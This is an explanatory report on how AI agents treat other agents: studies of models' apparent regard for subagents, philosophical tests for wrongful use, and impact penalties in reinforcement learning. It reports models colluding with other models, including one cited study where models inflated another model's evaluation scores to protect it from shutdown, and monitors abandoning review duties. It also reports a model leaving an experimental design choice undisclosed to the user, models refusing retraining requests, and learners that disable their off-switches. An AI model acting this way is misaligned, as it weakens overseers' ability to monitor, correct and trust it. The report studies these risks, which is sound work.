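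A model's assigned job seems to affect whether it helps other agents at least as much as any general kindness does. GPT gave away testing capacity in 95 per cent of sessions but purchasing funds in only 3 per cent, although in both cases a small sacrifice would have let the other agent finish everything. Its instructions for purchasing were to complete its assigned purchases, whereas those for testing were only to do what the situation called for, which may explain some of the gap. Claude nearly always gave some capacity away when Cassel and colleagues told it that it was responsible for how capacity was shared among all the agents, but almost never did when they told it that its aim was to clear its own backlog.

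Claude came first overall, showing apparent regard 38 per cent of the time, against 27 to 32 per cent for the others. All three researchers list an affiliation with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models did most of the judging in the manager and researcher settings, where Claude scored highest. The judges did not see which model they were rating, which reduces the risk of favouritism. On the bottom four rows of the table, which come almost entirely from logs and need no judge, Grok averages about 59 per cent, while Claude averages about 37 per cent and ranks fourth out of five. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight comfort and expressions of concern get compared with material help.

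### What the models respond to

Claude showed regard in 48 per cent of cases when the other agent was also a Claude model and in 36 per cent when it wasn't. Gemini also favoured its own family. Grok treated other Grok models worse, partly because Grok rarely asked for help. In the computing queue it asked in 23 per cent of runs, while the other models asked in at least 86 per cent. As a monitor, Claude also seemed to protect subagents named Claude more often, but the difference nearly vanished when the researchers repeated the test with more runs.

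Swapping the agents' names in 320 purchasing sessions tested whether Claude was responding to the other agent's name or its behaviour. Claude gave funds to 55 per cent of agents labelled as Claude and 21 per cent of those labelled as GPT. The agent's actual model made almost no difference (37 per cent for Claude and 39 per cent for GPT). A label can't change how well off the recipient is, so Claude was not tracking the recipient's welfare here.

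Claude also expressed more concern about experiments on models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, even though it saw only each model's name. Across 66 models, the rank correlation between parameter count and concern was 0.86. When asked to deceive a very small model, Claude reasoned that this "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Size could be a sensible clue if larger models are more likely to have welfare, but nobody has shown that they are.

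In a scripted version of the forum setting, Claude kept to its own task when the peer showed no distress or moderate distress, but nearly always helped when the distress was high. In the monitor setting, the insulted "subagent" was only fixed text that Claude had written beforehand, yet the models intervened in 61 per cent of cases overall.

Cassel and colleagues claim to measure only *apparent* welfare regard, because a model might be reacting to upsetting language, generalising from its training to be helpful, or assuming that the other agent shares its goals. In the manager setting, 91 per cent of the episodes with comfort also included advice to ignore the insults, which might be kindness or a way to keep the subagent working. The researchers also assume that what is good for people, such as kind words and finished tasks, would be good for models, but admit that this could be wrong.

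### The cost of each mistake

If subagents do have welfare, treating them only as tools could cause very large-scale harm. Cassel and colleagues point out that messages from other AI systems may become most of what a model encounters, and that a growing share of AI research consists of models experimenting on models, often in situations designed to go badly.

A learner can allow for uncertainty about whether another agent is a welfare subject by multiplying the possible harm $h$ by the probability $p$ that it is one. If the agent's welfare has weight $w$, a precaution whose burden is $c$ is worth taking when $pwh>c$. Suppose that $p$ is one in a thousand and an experiment puts a model through 1,000 distressing runs. Either all of the runs hurt the model or none do, but the expected harm is the same as for one run on a being that certainly can suffer. That justifies a small precaution, such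 as letting the model quit.

The difficulty is finding $p$. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues gives the probability that something is an agent. Using that probability for $p$ would give AlphaGo nearly full protection and the sleeping cat almost none.

If a learner treats a tool as if it had welfare, it wastes whatever it gives up to protect the tool. In one test, each time a monitor intervened to protect a subagent that consisted of fixed text, it left about 30 other conversations unreviewed. In a separate test, Cassel and colleagues varied the number of conversations that an intervention would leave unreviewed. Claude always intervened when that number was at most one, but in only 18 per cent of cases when it was 200.

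If AI systems have regard for each other's welfare, this may also weaken human oversight. Writers on AI welfare have identified confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as possible harms to AI systems, and these are also the standard ways to control them. Some safety schemes use one model to check another, which fails if the checker sides with the model it is checking. Cassel and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that regard for welfare leads to such collusion in current models. But they cite a study by Potter and others in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation scores.

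Cassel and colleagues saw no deliberate sabotage in their own experiments, but they found a milder problem. In 56 per cent of a sample of 160 experiments that Claude built, the instructions included a hint to the subject that its task might be impossible. Claude mentioned this wording to the user only once, although the hint could distort the results. The researchers think this was an oversight, since Claude nearly always disclosed the option to quit. Claude also refused or altered every request to train a model to hide or misreport its inner states. The researchers consider those refusals harmless, but warn that a general habit of refusing to retrain other models could be catastrophic if people came to depend on AI systems to do it.

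A monitor that shields another model from shutdown weakens human control by the same amount whether or not that model can suffer. If subagents did have welfare, there would also be a real conflict between their interests and human safety. Many precautions avoid this conflict. For example, a designer who is unsure whether a subagent has welfare can let it quit a hopeless task, as long as the user knows about it, and still keep the power to monitor the subagent and switch it off.

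## When using another agent is legitimate

Recognising that another agent has welfare doesn't settle whether using that agent is wrong. Waiters use customers to earn tips and customers use waiters to get a meal, usually without wronging anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, "using" is a neutral word, and what makes some uses wrong is a separate question. On a definition by the philosopher Samuel Kerstein, one agent uses another if it intentionally does something to or with them to achieve an end, and intends their presence or participation to contribute to that end. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing isn't using the singer, because she does nothing to or with him. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to stop a child falling from a balcony isn't using the spectator, because she doesn't intend his presence to help her reach the child.

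Five cases are useful for comparing the proposed tests:

- A tourist asks a stranger for directions.
- A firm hires a worker.
- A chess player beats an opponent.
- A self-driving car edges towards the next lane so that a driver brakes and leaves it a gap.
- A food bank's scheduling program keeps messaging a tired volunteer until she agrees to another shift.

Most people would accept the first three and have doubts about the other two. A good test should explain the difference.

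### Kant and consent

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. The difficulty lies in the word "merely". Kant's own example is a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. The lender, Kant says, cannot possibly agree to this treatment, and so cannot share the borrower's end. Philosophers have developed these remarks into several tests:

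- *Actual consent.* Has the other person agreed to the use? Pauline Kleingeld's stricter version also requires the user to make the use conditional on that agreement, as a matter of principle.
- *Possible consent.* Could the other person stop the use by refusing? Onora O'Neill argues that deception and coercion are wrong because they remove this power.
- *Rational consent.* Would the other person have sufficient reason to agree if the choice were theirs? This is Derek Parfit's test, and the reasons can include benefits to strangers.
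- *Sharing the end.* Could the other person pursue the user's immediate end without defeating an end of their own that they are unwilling to give up?

| Case | Agreed? | Could refuse? | Had reason to agree? | Could share the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | Yes, by answering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the job beats her alternatives | Yes |
| Chess | Yes, by playing | Yes, by not playing | Yes | No |
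| Driver | No | Only by risking a crash | Depends on the costs | Not if she insists on her place |
| Volunteer | Yes, eventually | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Playing chess fairly counts as wrong under the standard in the last column, because a player who wants to win cannot also pursue her opponent's victory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection about competitions in general.

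Whether a merge passes Parfit's test depends on how much each side gains or loses. In the earlier example, the car gained 4 by getting in front and the driver lost 5 by braking hard. She has no reason of her own to agree, and no impartial reason, because the total falls. If she lost only 3 by braking, she might have sufficient impartial reason to agree, and the merge would then pass. The car needs an estimate of her loss to apply this test, but not to check whether she actually consented.

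Parfit's test can permit too much. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. The healthy patient has strong reasons to refuse, but saving five lives may also give him sufficient reason to agree. If so, the test implies that the surgeon doesn't treat him merely as a means, even if he actually refuses.

Requiring actual consent is too strict in emergencies. An unconscious patient cannot agree to join a study of an experimental treatment, even if only that treatment could save him. The requirement is also too strict for trivial uses, such as standing where someone else's body shades your eyes. O'Neill's test would similarly wrongly fault a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger, because the jogger cannot refuse. Amending the test to blame only users who took away the other's power to refuse would excuse a man who sexually assaults a woman whom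 somebody else had drugged.

The volunteer's case shows a different weakness. On a common account, consent is voluntary if nobody coerced the person into giving it, and coercion means threatening to make someone worse off than if the two parties had never dealt with each other. The scheduling program makes no such threat, so her agreement after the ninth message counts as voluntary, even though she might have refused if the program had asked once and left her alone.

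Parfit also considered a more literal reading, on which we treat people merely as means if we use them and regard them as mere tools. He imagined a gangster who regards a barista this way but still pays for his coffee. The gangster's attitude is bad, but buying the coffee isn't wrong. A learner with a welfare weight of zero always resembles the gangster. If we judged it by attitude, everything it does would be wrong, including harmless purchases, so we need a test that distinguishes between its acts.

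An animal such as a cat cannot give informed consent or take up someone else's project, so a strict consent test would forbid using it even for its own benefit. But a rule about persons might not protect it at all.

### Useful victims and victims in the way

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, considered how harm comes about rather than whether the victim agreed. He revised the traditional doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect but wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The usual example compares two bombers who kill equal numbers of civilians. One bombs a military target and foresees the deaths, while the other bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender.

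The traditional doctrine leaves a loophole for the terror bomber, who could claim that he doesn't intend the civilians' deaths because he only needs them to seem dead until the war ends. Quinn answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, that the bomber deliberately involves the civilians in an explosion because involving them serves his purpose, and this harms them. Quinn called this *direct agency* and thought it needed a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his purposes.

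Direct agency is *opportunistic* if the agent gains from the victim's presence, and *eliminative* if the agent removes a victim who is in the way. Jonathan Quong's test, which *The Scope of the Means Principle* examines, helps to separate the two by checking whether the act could succeed if the other person, and everything that rightfully belongs to them, were absent. A pricing program could earn nothing without buyers, so its use of them is opportunistic. A cleaning robot that shuts a cat in a cupboard is eliminative, because it would do just as well if there were no cat. A robot that drives over a sleeping cat on its shortest route harms the cat through indirect agency, because it intends nothing for the cat.

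Asking for directions passes Quinn's test because it normally harms nobody. Losing at chess can be a harm, especially if there is prize money, and the winner causes it by directly involving the loser. Quinn excused competition by limiting his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights regardless of intention. The volunteer's lost evening also comes from direct agency, but it is unclear whether nine polite messages violate a right.

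The result for the driver is less obvious. On an empty road the gap would already be there, so the car is treating her as an obstacle rather than exploiting her presence. If eliminative agency is the less serious kind, Quinn's distinction implies that the car's behavior is less serious too. But Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, argues that opportunistic killings are not in general worse than eliminative ones. He cites a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which someone fleeing a maniac pushes a bystander off a bridge because the bystander is blocking it, which is plainly wrong even though the victim was only in the way.

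Quong replies that the bystander has a claim to the space he occupies, so pushing him off uses something that is his. By the same reasoning, the car uses the driver's place in the lane. Ross doubts that people's rights over themselves extend to the space around them. If Quong is right, the car's manoeuvre is wrong only if the driver was entitled to that stretch of road, which depends on traffic rules.

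Limiting Quinn's principle to violations of rights creates another problem. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines an heir who asks his wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. Lightning kills the uncle, a one-in-a-million accident. In a second version, the heir sends him out hoping that lightning will kill him. The request violates no right in the first version, so it violates none in the second, and Quinn's principle gives no grounds for condemning the heir in either.

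Even with the limit, the principle covers some people it shouldn't. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) gives an example. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary on a date, but Sam is sitting there. To get Sam to leave, Jack lies to him about some music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack violated Sam's right not to be deceived and deliberately involved him in a plan that led to his death, so he meets Quinn's definition, although he is nothing like a terror bomber. Quinn could require that the harm come from the same aspect of the involvement that was useful. But the terror bomber only needed the civilians to seem dead, so this change would bring back the loophole.

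Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that people can perform permissible acts for the reasons Quinn found objectionable. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) still defends a secular doctrine built on Quinn's distinction. The distinction captures something about the terror bomber, but it is less useful for deciding what a robot may do to whoever is in its way.

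### Fair shares

Using someone can seem wrong even when they agree to it and gain from it. The philosopher Nancy Davis discusses a case in which a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer, can refuse it and wants the schooling for her children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation. The mother's case is arguably mutually beneficial exploitation, if her children's schooling is worth more to her than her freedom.

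Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation is wrong because it divides the gains unfairly. Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer compared each side's share with what it would have received in a hypothetical competitive market. Suppose a warehouse gains 30 an hour from a worker's labour, and her next best option is worth 8 an hour. Any wage in between leaves both better off. If a competitive market would pay 20 but the warehouse is the only employer in town and pays 9, the worker gets 1 of the 22 units they create together, instead of 12. She consents and benefits, but on this account the warehouse still exploits her.

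The test also shows what is wrong with the pricing programs. Their buyers chose to buy and could have walked away, so the programs largely pass the consent tests. But they charged well above the competitive price, which a designer could detect from costs and demand without modelling how any buyer feels.

Ruth Sample objects that competitive markets are a conservative standard of fairness. If hundreds of desperate people compete for the warehouse job, the competitive wage may be close to 9, and the worker has no complaint under that standard. The standard also ignores how well off the two sides are apart from the deal. And it covers only exchanges, so it doesn't apply to a chess game, which has no price, or to the driver, who never agreed to a trade. If we applied it to the volunteer, we would have to call her first, cheerful shift as unfair as the one she agreed to under pressure, because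 a market would pay for both.

### Three formal tests

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, wrote a version of Kant's rule that a computer can check. A modeller lists the available actions, their consequences, the goal of each action, the people concerned, and whether each action or consequence affects a person well or badly. Then:

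- An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively.
- It treats them as a *means*, on the first reading, if they are affected by the action or by one of its consequences, and that event is a but-for cause of a goal.
- On the second reading, it treats them as a means if the action or anything it causes affects them at all.

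The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

This rule can forbid an act that benefits everybody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will make Celia happy. The rule forbids the gift unless Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals, even though both women are just as pleased either way. Lindner and Bentzen accept that this is demanding. A taxi passenger, for instance, has to include the driver's earning money among her goals.

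A learner's goals are most naturally taken from its objective. A tourist robot that earns reward only for reaching the museum treats nobody as an end. If its question affects the stranger at all, the rule forbids asking for directions, along with the other four cases. Adding each person's benefit to the goals could make all five permissible, including the car's manoeuvre, because the rule doesn't weigh the harm done by the means against the good done by the goal. The rule can therefore detect a goal that leaves someone out, but it can't distinguish the tourist's question from the car's manoeuvre.

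The two readings differ over side effects. If a second driver behind the first also has to brake, the car gains nothing from her braking, so only the second reading protects her. Neither reading protects people the agent doesn't know it is affecting, because the models represent only what the agent considers possible. A learner that has never represented Ruth as a person could use her without breaking the rule. The definitions also don't mention consent. They permit Bob to walk past a drowning woman unless they are combined with a further principle that favours actions whose goals benefit the most people.

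*Instrumental control incentives* come from diagrams in which arrows run from a decision $D$ to the things it affects and on to the agent's utility $U$. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over a variable $X$ if its best policy does well partly because $X$ responds to what it does. Formally, for some decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}],$$

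for every optimal policy $\pi^*$. Here $\mathrm{pa}$ is what the agent knows when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if $X$ behaved as though the decision had been $d$. For the car, $X$ is whether the driver brakes. By edging over, it gets the gap and earns 10. If the driver reacted as though it had kept straight, there would be no gap and it would earn 6, so it has an incentive to control her braking.

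A designer can check part of this from the diagram alone. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that if no path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility, no model that fits the diagram contains the incentive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that if such a path exists, at least one model that fits the diagram does contain it. A path therefore shows that the incentive is possible, and the designer needs the actual numbers to confirm it.

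The warning applies in all five cases. A tourist's success depends on the stranger's answer just as the car's depends on the driver's braking, and a good chess player may aim to provoke a mistake. The warning doesn't apply to the second driver, even if she hurts her neck, because her braking doesn't affect the car's reward. So the incentive test detects a reason to influence someone, but not whether that person consents or is harmed as a side effect.

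*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines *intention* for the behaviour an agent has actually adopted, whether or not it is the best available. An agent intends an effect if guaranteeing that effect in advance would make some alternative at least as good as what it did. The car edges over in order to make the first driver brake, because if she were certain to brake anyway, keeping straight would earn it the same 10. The second driver's braking is only a side effect, because edging over would still be worth 4 more than keeping straight if she were certain to brake.

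This definition separates McMahan's two heirs. If lightning were certain to strike his uncle anyway, the heir who wants the money would have no reason to send him outside, while the innocent heir would still want the windows closed. But a polite tourist intends to get an answer as surely as a mugger intends to get a wallet. Intention can explain why an agent involved someone, but whether that person agreed is a separate fact, which none of the three tests includes.

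### Two worlds that look the same

This argument is original to this report but draws on the distinctions above. A delivery robot can save a minute by crossing Ruth's driveway while she is at work. In one version of the case, she is happy for robots to use it. In the other, she minds but has told only her sister. There is no sign or camera, and the robot's observations and its reward for every course of action are the same in both versions.

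The robot must behave the same way in both worlds. At the start it has seen the same things in each, so its policy picks the same action, or the same probabilities if it chooses at random. Both worlds then return the same observation and reward, so the same is true at every later step. If the robot crosses, it wrongs Ruth in the world where she minds, and if it goes round, it gives up a harmless gain in the world where she doesn't. If it crosses half the time, it has a 50% chance of making the corresponding mistake in each world. Further training on the same observations and rewards cannot help.

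Someone could reply that nobody is to blame for what they couldn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which legitimacy depends on whether the user could reasonably believe that the other person consented. On such an account, the robot might wrong nobody in either world. But a robot trained only on delivery times has no need to form any belief about consent, and Ruth would still have robots on her driveway against her wishes.

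The argument also applies to people, who cannot read minds either. They usually have evidence, though, because consent and refusal tend to leave observable signs. People nod, sign contracts and lock gates, and a robot can ask. Perfectly matched worlds are therefore rare. But, as with the cat, information alone gives a reward-driven learner no reason to hold back. If Ruth puts a "no robots" notice on her gate and the reward stays the same, the robot still does better by crossing because it saves a minute.

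If the designer adds a reward for obtaining consent, the robot has a reason both to look for agreement and to produce it, as the scheduling program does with its ninth message. A recorded "yes" is good evidence of consent only if the learner didn't manufacture it, and the log may look the same whether the other agent agreed willingly or was worn down.

Cautious defaults are another reply. If the harmless gain is worth $G$, the wrong costs $L$, and the other person consents with probability $c$, then using them without asking is worthwhile only if

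$$cG>(1-c)L,\quad\text{or}\quad c>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose that crossing has a value of 1, wronging Ruth has a value of −10, and 95 per cent of householders don't mind. Crossing without asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average, and always going round is worth 0. If the trouble of asking counts as −0.1, asking first is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so it is clearly the best choice. This reply mostly succeeds where asking is quick and people can answer freely.

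It doesn't refute the argument, though. The designer had to supply the values of $c$ and $L$, because the robot's reward is the same whether Ruth minds or not. Holding back can also be harmful or impractical. A robot that may not touch anyone without consent would leave the collapsed jogger to die, and one that had to ask every pedestrian before moving through a crowd would never arrive, so somebody has to decide when silence counts as permission.

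Property rights and law often settle that decision already. Under a rule that robots stay off private land unless the owner has invited them, the robot would go around Ruth's land in both worlds without estimating her wishes. It would lose only a minute whenever she wouldn't have minded, and she could prevent that delay by giving permission. Quong's principle against harmful use relies on such entitlements, since it protects a person's body and rightful property.

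*The Scope of the Means Principle* argues that rights settled in advance cannot explain every case in which using someone is wrong. Billy is sliding on ice into the path of a runaway trolley, and his body would slow it enough to save five people from paralysis. Sarah could easily catch him, but lets him slide so that the trolley hits him. On the paper's account, this is wrong because she uses him. Yet he seems to have no independent right to rescue, since Sarah could permissibly save five people from another trolley if she had to choose between them and him. A learner that checked only prior rights would therefore find no objection to letting him slide.

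Law also protects some interests better than others. The driver may have priority in her lane, but the volunteer has no legal claim against a persistent scheduling program. Ownership can even let the wrong party consent. The cattle in the irrigation example belong to the farmer, so the farmer gives permission. A controller that relied on ownership would treat his agreement as settling how much water they get, within the limits of animal-welfare law.

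## Penalties on impact

A designer who can't list every right a learner might violate, or every harm it might do, can instead penalize it for changing things. An *impact penalty* is a deduction from reward for changing the world, or what can be achieved in it, relative to a baseline. It puts into practice the idea, mentioned earlier, of keeping attributes at their present level when the objective omits them. The designer doesn't need to estimate welfare or list who matters. The hope is that most ways of hurting someone change the world more than the task requires.

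Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the learner brings about, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures how much the two states differ, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a kitchen robot gains 1 by taking a short cut through a vase and 100 by making an omelette. If the broken vase and the broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1, and $\beta$ is 10, the robot walks round the vase but still breaks the eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would prevent the robot from making the omelette, however much anyone wanted it.

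### What to compare the world with

The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the learner began. It works well if only the learner changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show what happens when something else changes it too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The learner gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone. But eating the sushi can't be undone, so a learner penalised for deviations from the starting state loses reward when the customer eats. With two of the three deviation measures tested, the learner took the sushi away.

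Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also reports it in a learner that made a detour to stop a pallet from reaching a person.

The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the learner had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the learner has no reason to intervene. This is the counterfactual comparison from the philosophy of harm, with doing nothing as the default action. It causes a different problem, *offsetting*, in which the learner undoes the effects of its own actions to reduce the penalty. A lifeguard robot with this baseline would have a reason to return a rescued swimmer to the water. In another grid world, a vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the learner gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline,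 so every step with it intact counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 1 for each such step and 18 steps remain, the learner can avoid most of the 18-point penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the learner had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The learner receives one penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so there is no penalty for leaving it alone.

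Comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The learner uses a model of the world to predict what would follow if it did nothing from now on, starting once from the result of its action and once from the baseline, and compares the two futures. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a learner will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the penalty is based on its ability to stay switched on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, a single-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, while a comparison with being shut down gives 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

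Even with rollouts, a penalty can fail to give a robot a reason to prevent delayed damage from its own earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the robot for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the robot has no reason to close the door. Under the inaction baseline it does have a reason, because the vase would be intact if the robot had stayed at home.

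Closing the door is therefore a kind of offsetting that people want. The 2020 paper returns to comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and relies on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. If a robot earns reward for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it, it gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, and the crash would spill any coffee in the car. The stepwise baseline therefore does not penalize a self-driving program for spilling the coffee. Neglect also goes unpenalized. The doctor who treats nobody receives no penalty, and neither does an irrigation controller that never opens the cattle's valve, because its behavior matches its baseline exactly.

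### Lost options

The simplest deviation measure is whether the learner can still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act makes this impossible, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the learner has to break one, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest.

*Relative reachability* measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

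$$d_{RR}(x;b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}.$$

Here $x$ is the present state, $b$ is the baseline state, and $y$ runs over all $n$ possible states. $R(x;y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$. Without discounting, it is the probability that the learner can ever get from $x$ to $y$. The formula averages the losses in reachability relative to the baseline over all $n$ states, counting any gain as zero.

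For example, suppose a cleaning robot can stand on any of five tiles, and the cat is either unhurt or permanently injured, which makes ten states. While the cat is unhurt, the robot can reach all ten. After injuring the cat, it can reach only the five in which the cat is injured, so the deviation is 5/10 = 0.5. But the measure protects the cat only as it would protect a vase. If the robot terrifies the cat every morning and the cat calms down every afternoon, all the calm states remain reachable, so the undiscounted penalty is zero. A discounted version penalizes only the delay before the cat is calm again. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the same criticism of penalties on irreversible effects in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*: such penalties may let a learner repeat a reversible harm indefinitely.

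The measure also penalises each further injury less. If several cats can each be unhurt or injured, every injury halves the number of states the robot can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for the first injury, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth, so a robot that has already hurt nine cats has almost no incentive to spare the next one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily, perhaps with weights learnt from human feedback, but then somebody has to judge which states matter.

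### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and the learner works out how well it could pursue each one. The penalty for an action $a$ is the total change in those values compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

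The learner then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight. The scale is usually the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Those rewards don't need to be related to what people want. Turner and colleagues drew 30 at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1, and found that five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go along with the ability to pursue others. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that involves it, including goals nobody has thought of yet.

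They tested the method on five small grids:

- A crate blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner for good.
- A person paces back and forth across the route, and contact removes them from the grid.
- The learner can disable its off-switch.
- The learner earns reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, and could put it back.
- A pallet is on its way to a person, and the learner could block it.

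| Learner | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| With starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| With inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

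The penalty protects the pacing person in much the same way that relative reachability protects the cat. The random rewards depend on the whole state, including the person's position, so removing the person changes how much of those rewards the learner could collect.

The last row shows why the formula counts gains as well as losses. A learner that avoids being switched off keeps options it would otherwise have lost, so its attainable values exceed the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't count the increase. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can make it harder for the learner to bring about changes that people want.

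### A shared key

Suppose Ruth and a delivery robot share the key to the storeroom where she charges her wheelchair. While the key hangs on its hook, the robot's attainable value is 6, because Ruth sometimes has the key. If the robot took the key for good, that value would be 10, so the penalty for taking it is |10 − 6| = 4. With a weight of 1 and no scaling, the robot leaves the key unless taking it would add more than 4 to its task reward. The robot needs no information about Ruth, because the penalty discourages it from gaining options for itself. A penalty on losses alone would be zero here, and the robot would take the key.

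Now suppose the robot already has the key in its compartment when Ruth arrives. If it keeps the key, its attainable value is 10. If it does nothing, it still has the key and the value is still 10, so the penalty is |10 − 10| = 0. The value Ruth can attain falls from 10 to 0, but the formula has no term for that loss.

The penalty even discourages the robot from correcting the harm. Handing the key over would lower the robot's attainable value from 10 to 6, which would incur a penalty of 4. The inaction baseline would help if the robot had taken the key itself, because the robot would keep being penalized for the difference until it gave the key back. It wouldn't help if the robot's owner had put the key in the compartment before switching the robot on.

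A penalty for changing the learner's options protects other agents when harming them would also change what the learner can do. This covers many collisions and most cases where the learner takes shared resources. It misses harm that leaves the learner's options unchanged, unless the designer bases the penalty on the other agents' options instead.

The penalty also applies regardless of whether a change is good. Burden and colleagues ran experiments in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. SafeLife scores a learner's side effects by comparing the likely future of the board with the future it would have had without the learner. Destroying all the existing green cells scores 1, but causing extra green cells to grow can score more than 1. Burden and colleagues remark that whether the extra growth is worse than the destruction depends on what the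 cells represent and on one's moral philosophy.

### Future tasks

The 2020 paper derives its method from a single assumption, that side effects matter because somebody may later want the learner to do something else in the same place. While working on its current task, the learner imagines a second task with a randomly chosen goal state, and earns extra reward for being in a good position to do it:

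$$r_{\text{extra}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\,\big[F(1)\,V_1^*(s)+F(2)\,V_2^*(s)+\dots\big],\qquad V_i^*(s)=\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the learner would need to reach that task's goal from state $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. If the learner breaks a vase, every future task that needs the vase becomes impossible and adds nothing to the sum.

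Used alone, this reward again encourages the learner to interfere, because eating the sushi also makes some future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues calculate this incentive in a world with two states, where doing nothing leads irreversibly from state 0 to state 1. The learner has a reason to prevent the change whenever $F(0)>(1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(s)$ is the probability that the future task needs state $s$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, it would leave the customer alone only if tasks that need an empty dish were at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need a full one.

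To remove this incentive, the learner also imagines a copy of itself that did nothing during the current task. Both then set out for the same goal, and the future task pays only when both have arrived:

$$V_i^*(s,s')=\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big].$$

The idle copy can never reach a state with the sushi uneaten, so that task is worth zero whatever the learner does, and the learner gains nothing by taking the dish. If a vase would have survived, however, the task of reaching it is worth $\gamma^3$ when the copy and the learner can each do so in three steps, and zero when the learner has broken it.

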